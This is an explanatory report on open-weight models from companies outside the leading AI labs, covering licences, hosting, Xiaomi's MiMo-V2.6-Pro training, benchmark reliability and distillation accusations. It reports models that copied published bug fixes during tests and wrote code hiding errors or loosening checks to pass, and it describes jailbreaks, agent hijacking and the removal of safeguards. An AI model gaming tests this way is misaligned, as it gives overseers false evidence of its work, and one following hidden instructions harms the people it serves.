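# Open-Weight AI Models from Companies Outside the Leading Labs, and the Decision to Adopt Them

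## Open-weight models and what it means to adopt one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the best-known AI products use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, which run on computers their makers control. Users send requests to these models over the internet and get answers back, but can't download the models themselves. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI, for example, published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019.

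Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In December 2025, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues counted 22 Chinese releases above the best American one on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on answers (*Beyond DeepSeek*). They warn that developers can game the leaderboard. Some of these Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, exist to build AI. Others, such as the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, make their money from other businesses.

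A business or ministry that adopts an open-weight model chooses the model, accepts its legal terms, and decides whose computers will run it. The last decision greatly affects security, because the same weights can run on a server in Beijing or on a machine with no internet connection.

### Weights, training and compression

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each fragment.

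A model's weights are random at the start of training. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, checks how much probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights very slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds use example conversations, graded answers and tasks with checkable results to shape the model's manner, its skill with tools and its tendency to refuse certain requests. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, and nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading them. Downloading the weights avoids the cost of training, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

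Training can also continue after release. In fine-tuning, someone trains a model's finished weights further on a smaller set of data, such as legal drafts or text in a language the original handles badly. The result is a derivative model. Fine-tuning on different data can also make a model stop refusing requests.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that a small "student" picks up some of the abilities of a large "teacher". In January 2025, DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. So a model with DeepSeek's name on it may be largely another company's work, which complicates any rule about where a model comes from.

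Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each and one terabyte at 8 bits. The rounding can change the model's behaviour a little, and sometimes more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the standards agency NIST that tests AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its users. They then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had done no serious damage. An adopter who buys GLM-5.2 from two companies may well get different weights from each.

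### Why open weights are not open source

People often call these models open source, but the term overstates what users get. In ordinary software, the source is the human-readable text from which programmers build a program. Anyone who has it can read what the program does, change a line and build it again. Weights are closer to the built program. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open weights as providing the finished artifact without the blueprint.

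A usable release needs more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" only if it also comes with the tokenizer (which cuts text into numbered fragments), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it, but does not require the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, asks for much more. Its board approved a definition for AI in October 2024. According to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, that definition requires a developer to give unrestricted access to the weights, the code used to build and train the system, the code that assembled the dataset, and the training data. A developer who cannot distribute the data may instead provide information detailed enough to reproduce it. *Reimagining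 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this exception remains contested. Its table of degrees of openness places the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 at the fully open end and DeepSeek-R1 among the models with open weights only.

Cable and Black, in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA that users who lack a model's training data have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate its vulnerabilities. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. An investigator with the training data could at least search for the examples that planted it, but one with only the weights has to find the trigger by testing the model or studying its internal calculations. Either method might work, and an outsider can't do either properly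 on a closed model, but both are much less direct than reading source code.

### Licences

The developer's licence sets out what others may do with the weights. Two standard software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, dominate. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 gives similar permissions and adds a patent grant, which protects users from being sued by the licensor over patented techniques in the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed 500 leading models and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences of this kind, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

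Other licences attach conditions. Some forbid certain uses, some limit the model to research, and some, like the modified MIT licence on Kimi K2, require very large commercial users to display the model's name. Chinese developers have tended to loosen their terms over time. Alibaba restricted two sizes of its September 2024 Qwen 2.5 to research, then released the more capable Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025.

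It is unclear how enforceable these conditions are. A licence of this type is essentially a copyright licence, and courts have not settled whether weights, which no human wrote, can be copyrighted. Enforcement is also hard in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A company with customers and a legal department would still be unwise to count on the conditions going unenforced. Even the most permissive licence grants only rights the developer held, so people with rights over the training data may still have claims.

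### Three ways to use the same model

An organisation can use an open-weight model through the developer's own service, through a third-party host, or by self-hosting.

Using an open-weight model through the developer's own app or programming interface is much like using a closed model. Every prompt goes to the developer's servers, and the developer can replace the model overnight, add filters or close the account. The difference is that the weights are public, so the customer can run the model elsewhere if the service changes or stops.

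A host is a cloud company that downloads the weights, runs them and sells access. Prompts go to the host, and the developer sees them only if the host passes them on. The host also picks the version, the compression and the settings. Government testers use hosts too. NIST has looked for companies to run open-weight models for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. Where the host is based also matters. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud offering in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that for a country that wants control over its own AI, a foreign cloud remains a dependency no matter how open the model is.

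Self-hosting means running the weights on hardware the user owns or rents. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, did this in 2026 after a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Its investigators first tried leading US models, but guardrails blocked their requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). They then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* by the security company F5. This avoided the refusals and kept the incident data in-house.

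| Way of use | Who sees the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host | The host | The host; the user too, if the host offers fine-tuning | The host, though the user can look for the same weights elsewhere |
| Self-hosting | The user; on rented machines, possibly the cloud provider | The user | The user; on rented machines, also the cloud provider |

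The developer has no entry in the last row because it cannot recall weights once they are public. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would be unable to control how people use or modify the model after release. This partly benefits adopters, since no supplier can take the model away, but it also means no supplier can repair their copies. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas a self-hosting organisation has to notice the new version, test it and install it.

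Safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, also depend on how the model is used. Developers train some safeguards into the weights and build others around the model, such as separate programs that screen questions and answers. A download includes only the trained-in safeguards. Users have to add any screening themselves, and they can usually remove the trained-in safeguards if they want to.

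Tests of these models regularly include two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, make the agent work for an attacker. The attacks threaten different people, so their importance depends on how a company uses the model. If the model is only for staff, a jailbreak mostly lets an employee see something they could have found elsewhere, while a hijacked agent with access to the company's mailbox can do the company real harm. Jailbreaks are a much greater concern for a public chatbot.

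### Who the developers are, and whose models governments test

In this report, a non-lab developer is a company outside the leading AI labs, especially one whose main business is not building AI models. Xiaomi and Meituan are the clear examples. A specialist developer is a company whose main business is building AI models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

The lines between these types of company are blurred. Alibaba and Tencent are platform companies that make their money from shopping, games, messaging and cloud computing, but both have large AI laboratories, so neither label fits them well. Both have also invested in Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which was still funding it when Meinhardt and colleagues profiled the company. In 2023, DeepSeek might have looked like a finance company's side project.

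"Frontier-class" is looser still. It describes a model close enough to the strongest public models to compete with them on demanding work, and it means little without a date and a test. In CAISI's July 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, against 98.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, it scored 41.7, against 78.0 for GPT-5.5 and 60.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. PortBench separates the models better, because all three are near the ceiling on the mathematics problems. CAISI also keeps PortBench's problems private, so developers cannot train on them. On that evidence, GLM-5.2 was frontier-class at school-level competition mathematics but well short of that standard in one hard kind of software work.

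Nearly all the government evidence of this quality concerns specialist developers. The open-weight evaluations in NIST's list of CAISI news cover models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the subject of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The change followed President Trump's instruction to federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reported in September.)

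The testers' brief most likely explains the pattern. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the job of examining the most powerful systems for national security risks, as MeriTalk notes, so its staff test the top-ranked models. They judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes their September 2026 judgment that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The absence of Xiaomi and Meituan from the list therefore doesn't show that anyone has tested their models and found them sound.

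Some of this evidence still applies to them. Findings that follow from the weights being public, such as how easily safeguards can be removed, apply to a phone maker's model as much as to Z.ai's. Results that depend on how a company trained its model are less likely to apply. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than the other open-weight models it had tested. If specialist developers' models differ that much, one developer's score is a poor guide to how Meituan's model would perform.

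Developers' own testing does not fill the gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes four ways of evaluating models for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family had been evaluated in all four ways, and most in none.

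## How a phone maker and a delivery company came to release leading models

Xiaomi, which sells phones, household gadgets and electric cars, released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the world, in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that it scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It tied with xAI's Grok 4.7, a closed model launched the same day, and beat Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (41) and DeepSeek V4.1 Pro (36). Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first of 114 large open-weight models, whose median score is 18.

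The lead did not last long. By December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis ranking, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Still, Xiaomi had improved a lot in five months. Its previous flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, came out in April 2026, and Vals AI's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* places it 40th of 45 models on the evaluator's own index. The new model is the same size, so the improvement must have come from how Xiaomi trained it.

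### The design of MiMo-V2.6-Pro

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each fragment of text, or token. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a model with 70 layers, nearly all of which contain 384 separate blocks of weights called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router selects only eight experts for a given token. An operator needs enough memory for all 1.02 trillion weights, but processing a token takes roughly as much computation as in a 42-billion-weight model.

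MiMo also saves computation on long documents. In an ordinary language model, every layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes more and more computation as the text grows. In MiMo, 60 of the 70 layers compare each token with only the previous 128, and the other ten compare it with all the earlier ones. This makes it practical to process up to a million tokens at once, which matters for software agents that read many files and keep long records of their own work. The model accepts text, images, audio and video. Xiaomi published it under the permissive MIT licence.

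Xiaomi first trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, images and audio. In a "mid-training" stage, it added records of AI agents carrying out realistic jobs. It then gave the model a short round of training on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, the stage that drew most of the attention.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights so that whatever worked becomes more likely. Xiaomi ran 30 rounds of this, which engineers call steps. Each step went roughly like this:

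1. Software drew 1,568 tasks from a large pool. In the run as a whole, 68 per cent of tasks were coding, 13 per cent visual design, 12 per cent general use of software tools, 4 per cent cybersecurity and 3 per cent following long contexts.
2. The model attempted each task 16 times, which makes 1,568 × 16 = 25,088 attempts. These were long pieces of work in which the model read files, ran commands and corrected mistakes. The average attempt came to between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens.
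3. Graders scored every attempt. For code this mostly meant running automated tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Software compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward.
5. The training program changed the weights slightly, raising the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowering it for those with a negative one.

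Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's software discards such groups and draws others. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

Under pass-or-fail rewards, a clumsy fix that passes the tests gets the same reward as a good one. For much of its coding work, Xiaomi therefore used a second AI model to compare the passing attempts and shift credit towards the better ones. In the example, suppose the second model rates two of the four passes half as good as the others. Those two then get an advantage of 0.5 each, and the better two get 1.0 each. The four passes still total 3, and the failures stay at −0.25.

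Xiaomi tested this on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller model in the series. In a run without the comparison, attempts kept getting longer until many hit the length limit. Audits also found that models trained this way increasingly wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks in order to pass.

Over the 30 steps, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi said this took under six days on thousands of chips and cost about $2.62 million. Each step had 25,088 attempts, for a total of 752,640 at about $3.50 each. Based on Xiaomi's breakdown, roughly $1.50 of that paid for producing the attempt, $1.50 for updating the weights and 45 cents for grading.

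### What the $2.62 million leaves out

Building a leading model takes more than the $2.62 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning, because much of the work happened before that stage began. On DeepSWE, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0, the new model scored 58.4 at the start of reinforcement learning, and the finished product scored 71.9. Taken at face value, these scores mean that about three-quarters of the improvement came before reinforcement learning.

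The largest omission is the first stage of training, for which Xiaomi gives no price. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active weight per token, which comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations for 42 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need around 5 million hours, which would cost about $10 million at $2 an hour. The real figure could easily be half or twice that, and the estimate excludes any failed runs.

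Experiments cost money too. Xiaomi's researchers compared two reinforcement learning runs of the Pro model, one with the router frozen and one without. They found that the unfrozen router drifted, sending too many tokens to a few experts while others sat nearly unused. After 20 steps without freezing, the share of nearly idle experts in the layer they examined had risen from 0.5 to 22 per cent. If that run used full-sized steps, at about $87,000 each, it added about $1.7 million to the cost. The final runs also had problems, including memory faults and a grader that lost its network connection.

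To create training tasks, Xiaomi's staff collected real changes to public software projects, gathered requests from the company's own programmers, bought data from vendors, and built working imitations of office software for the model to practise on. They had an AI agent attempt each coding task four times, while another agent checked whether the tests were fair. The $3.50 excludes all of this work, as well as salaries, earlier MiMo models and the final stage of training, in which Xiaomi combined the skills of several specialised versions of the model.

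The figure shows only that once a company has a strong base model, a good collection of tasks and a skilled team, another large improvement can cost a few million dollars and take a week.

### How far to trust the scores

Artificial Analysis ran the tests behind the score of 46 itself, so the model's top place does not depend on Xiaomi's own testing. Xiaomi's more detailed results show the model level with the best closed models on some tasks and well behind them on others.

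| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software jobs) | 71.9 | 19.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 53.1 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89.9 | 65.2 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (newer version) | 34.9 | 1.5 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 47.9 | 16.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

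MiMo scores slightly higher than both closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it trails Claude Opus 5 by 14 points on the newer, harder version. A buyer who saw only the 2.1 results would overestimate MiMo relative to Opus 5. Scores on older tests are near the maximum, and developers have had more time to tune their models for them, deliberately or not.

MiMo's lead on AutomationBench also calls for some caution. Xiaomi tracked the model's score on this benchmark throughout reinforcement learning, and a version of it is one of the ten tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Tracking a test isn't cheating, but a team that watches a particular score will tend to make choices that raise it, which makes the result a slightly weaker guide to how the model performs on other work.

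A more serious doubt is that models can copy answers. Many coding tests use an old version of a real software project and require the model to fix a bug that programmers have since fixed. The published fix may still be in the project's recorded history or easy to download, and a model that finds it will pass the test without solving the problem. Vals AI has reported that MiMo took answers from the code history in many coding tasks.

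Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes the same habit. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the model installed a newer release and read the fix there. In other cases it downloaded the project's current source code or looked up the original discussion of the bug. Xiaomi responded by deleting later changes from each project's history, cutting off network access, and having an AI agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. It also added training examples in which the model catches itself and returns to the task. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent of attempts in the final runs, and those attempts earned no reward.

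That effort was thorough and candidly reported, but it mostly shows that the model stopped copying where copying had become difficult. The model could copy again in an outside test that leaves the history in place. How much this inflates MiMo's scores depends on the test. DeepSWE consists of original tasks, so there should be no published fix to find, and the score of 71.9 is probably more reliable than a result on a test built from old bug reports. The habit also matters outside testing, because an employer may be happy for a coding agent to find an existing fix but less happy if it ignores an instruction not to.

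### Meituan and Nvidia

Meituan, which delivers meals and groceries across China, released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, more than Xiaomi's flagship and nearly three times the 560 billion in the first LongCat model, which Meituan published in September 2025. Meituan already had engineers and data centres because its delivery business uses machine learning to match orders to couriers and predict arrival times.

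Meituan reportedly trained LongCat-2.0 on about 50,000 Chinese chips. Most leading models have depended on chips from the American company Nvidia, whose sales to China the US government restricts. If the report is right, a company outside the AI industry has trained a very large model without Nvidia chips. This doesn't show that Chinese chips are as good, because 50,000 is a large number and a company may need more Chinese chips, or more time, to do the same work.

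Nvidia is the best-known non-Chinese case. It makes its money from chips and publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, together with much of the data and many of the methods behind them. This is considerably more than most Chinese companies release, since their models usually come without training data. Nvidia is not an outsider to AI, because most of the industry runs on its products, and it doesn't have to wait for computing power. But it still fits the pattern of a company that gives models away and makes its money from something else, so the pattern isn't unique to China.

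### What lets an outsider catch up

Published research is probably the most important input. The method of scoring each attempt against its group comes from DeepSeek. Xiaomi took the practice of pausing unfinished attempts and resuming them in the next step from Moonshot, and the training method it switched to for large batches builds on work that Moonshot had scaled up. Its training software is based on Nvidia's free Megatron-LM. Xiaomi's engineers added a good deal of their own, but they started from techniques that rivals had already tested at great expense and published.

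Papers leave out much of what makes a training run succeed. Companies can learn some of it by hiring experienced researchers, and even one can save a newcomer months of mistakes. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi's MiMo team in 2025.

Money is less of an obstacle for Xiaomi than for a start-up. In its 2024 annual results, the company reported revenue of about 366 billion yuan, or some $50 billion. At that rate it takes in $2.62 million in under half an hour. It can also release several disappointing models in a row, as it arguably did, without persuading investors to pay for the next one.

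Computing power is harder to get. Just Security, a US law and policy publication, cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent. Designs like MiMo's, which leave most of the weights idle at any moment, are partly a way to cope with this shortage. The same article cites a more contentious explanation from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that large-scale distillation may be part of how Chinese labs approach American results with much less computing power.

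### The distillation dispute

Distillation can transfer a lot of ability from one model to another. Xiaomi trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo. Qwen's score on AutomationBench rose from 5.0 to 30.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning afterwards added only 2.8 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, distillation added 12.6 points and reinforcement learning added 3.0.

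Distilling one's own model is uncontroversial, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects to distilling a competitor's closed model without permission. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

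Xiaomi was not on that list, but it was on a longer one in September. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's charge that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations with their own models into Claude and trained on its responses, and that some of those conversations contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies. Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) puts the number of private requests in Xiaomi's case at 400,000.

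That is far fewer than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to operators linked to Alibaba, but it could still matter. If each response ran to 10,000 tokens, 400,000 of them would total 4 billion tokens. This is a tiny fraction of the 30 trillion tokens in MiMo's first stage of training, but it would be a useful quantity of worked examples for a later stage. Most of MiMo's improvement on DeepSWE did come before reinforcement learning, in the stages where such examples would be used. But better data of Xiaomi's own would produce the same pattern, so the scores can't establish whether such examples contributed.

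The case against Xiaomi therefore depends on Anthropic's account of its own records. Anthropic is well placed to know who used its service, but it also competes with Xiaomi. It made the accusation on September 10, about eleven days before MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out, in a report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Even if every detail is correct, the report doesn't establish how much of Claude's output was used in that model, or what difference it made.

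The US government made a similar claim about Moonshot in July 2026. It accused the company of covertly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, and of using Nvidia chips that export rules barred it from having, according to a summary in OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) identified the copied model as Claude Fable 5. This fits Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models. The two accounts may not be independent, since the agencies could well have got their information from Anthropic.

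The agencies accuse six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They don't name Xiaomi, so their advisory doesn't support the charge against it. Anthropic gave a count of accounts and exchanges, but the agencies go further and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates, but not in the period given. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, which anyone may download and use. These slips suggest that the lists were put together without much checking, but they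 don't show that the main accusation is false.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. If Anthropic is right about Xiaomi, the same is true of any low figure for MiMo, because Anthropic would have borne part of the cost of producing the examples.

Chinese commentators have mostly not addressed the stronger parts of Anthropic's complaint, which concern fake accounts and users' private conversations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, responds to an earlier accusation against Alibaba. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".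 Tian is right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic agrees, but his argument doesn't address either of those concerns.

Stopping the practice will be difficult. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers, without knowing why. Distillers can get around all three measures by buying data from proxy services, which resell access to American models and save their customers' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that this route is much harder to close than direct attacks. The original requests come from people who really want an answer. Martindale also reports that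 China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

For an organisation considering MiMo, the accusation about Xiaomi's service matters most in practice. If Xiaomi did pass users' conversations to Claude, it forwarded any confidential material in them to another company without its customers' knowledge. An organisation that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids that risk but still faces uncertainty about the model's origins, because an MIT licence from Xiaomi can't settle a claim that Anthropic might bring.

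### Why give a costly model away

Xiaomi says it released MiMo's weights to help other researchers reproduce and extend its work. It also published its training software, a small model distilled from MiMo, and about 7,000 practice tasks with automatic graders. Commercial reasons can also be inferred, though they are harder to prove.

By the time a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, it has already paid for training, which is the expensive part. Publishing means giving up the chance to be the only seller. Once MiMo's weights are out, any cloud company can run the model and compete with Xiaomi's own service, which charges $0.87 per million output tokens. That kind of competition threatens the main product of a developer such as Moonshot, but only a sideline of Xiaomi's. Xiaomi mainly needs good models inside its phones, cars and appliances, and it has those whether or not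 others use them too.

Publishing the weights also lets Xiaomi reach businesses it could not otherwise serve. Franzen points out that some businesses face restrictions on using servers in China. They can run the weights themselves instead of signing up for Xiaomi's service. Xiaomi earns nothing from them directly, but it gains programmers who know its models, build tools for them and report their faults. It also becomes a more attractive place for AI researchers to work. These benefits are valuable to a company that few people associated with AI two years ago.

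Nvidia has the simplest motive of the three. It sells the chips that organisations need to run their own models, so a free model that persuades a bank to build its own system can earn back many times its cost in chip sales. Meituan's case is closer to Xiaomi's. Its income comes from deliveries, and a rival that downloads LongCat still lacks Meituan's couriers.

Even so, these companies don't publish everything. MiMo's 30 steps drew on about 47,000 tasks, some perhaps more than once, so the 7,000 that Xiaomi released are probably a small part of its collection. Xiaomi also doesn't list its pre-training data as open. A competitor can use the finished model the day it is released, but would have to rebuild much of what produced it.

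## How fast capabilities spread once weights are public

Once a developer publishes a strong model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model the same day. But open-weight models reach a given level of ability later than closed models do. Most estimates from 2026 put this delay, called capability lag, between four and seven months.

The best measurements are of hacking ability, because governments worry about it most. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders who can use the strongest closed models time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

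### Putting models on one scale

To measure a lag, testers have to decide when two models are equally able. Average scores are a poor guide, since models often take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method first developed for comparing students who sit exams. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assumes that only the difference between them matters:

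odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of 1, or a 50 per cent chance of success. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten.

If one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, and the odds for a model 200 points ahead are 10^(200/400), or about 3.2. That is a chance of 3.2 / (3.2 + 1), or about 76 per cent. The same lead raises a 10 per cent chance to about 26 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to about 97 per cent. Two models that both solve nearly every task on a test will therefore get similar scores, even if they are many points apart.

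Software estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that best fit the recorded results. For CAISI's overall scale, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking. A model doesn't need to be run on every test in full. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the benchmark's tasks.

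The method's main weakness is that it describes each model with a single number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at software gets a number in between, which depends on how many tests of each kind the testers included.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of dates. It normally starts when a closed model comes out, so it excludes any time the company had the model internally before then. It can end either when an open-weight model first becomes available as a service or when its weights come out. For Kimi K3, those two dates were due to be up to 11 days apart, a small difference for a lag of several months.

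### GLM-5.2: six months behind overall, four in hacking

CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on June 16, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and a little over four months in hacking.

The individual scores vary more than those two figures suggest. The table gives percentages from CAISI's tests. It includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

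| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
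| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions but scores little more than half as high on ExploitBench. A buyer who wants a model to answer science questions might reasonably conclude that GLM-5.2 doesn't lag enough to matter.

The choice of test can also change the measured lag by months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most, since Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026. But on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so the lag there was more than four months. The private test is probably the better guide.

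CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards off to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so for someone the safeguards would stop, the open-weight model may be the first usable source of an ability that closed models have had for months.

### Kimi K3: better, but still well short

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published the results on July 23, before the weights were due.

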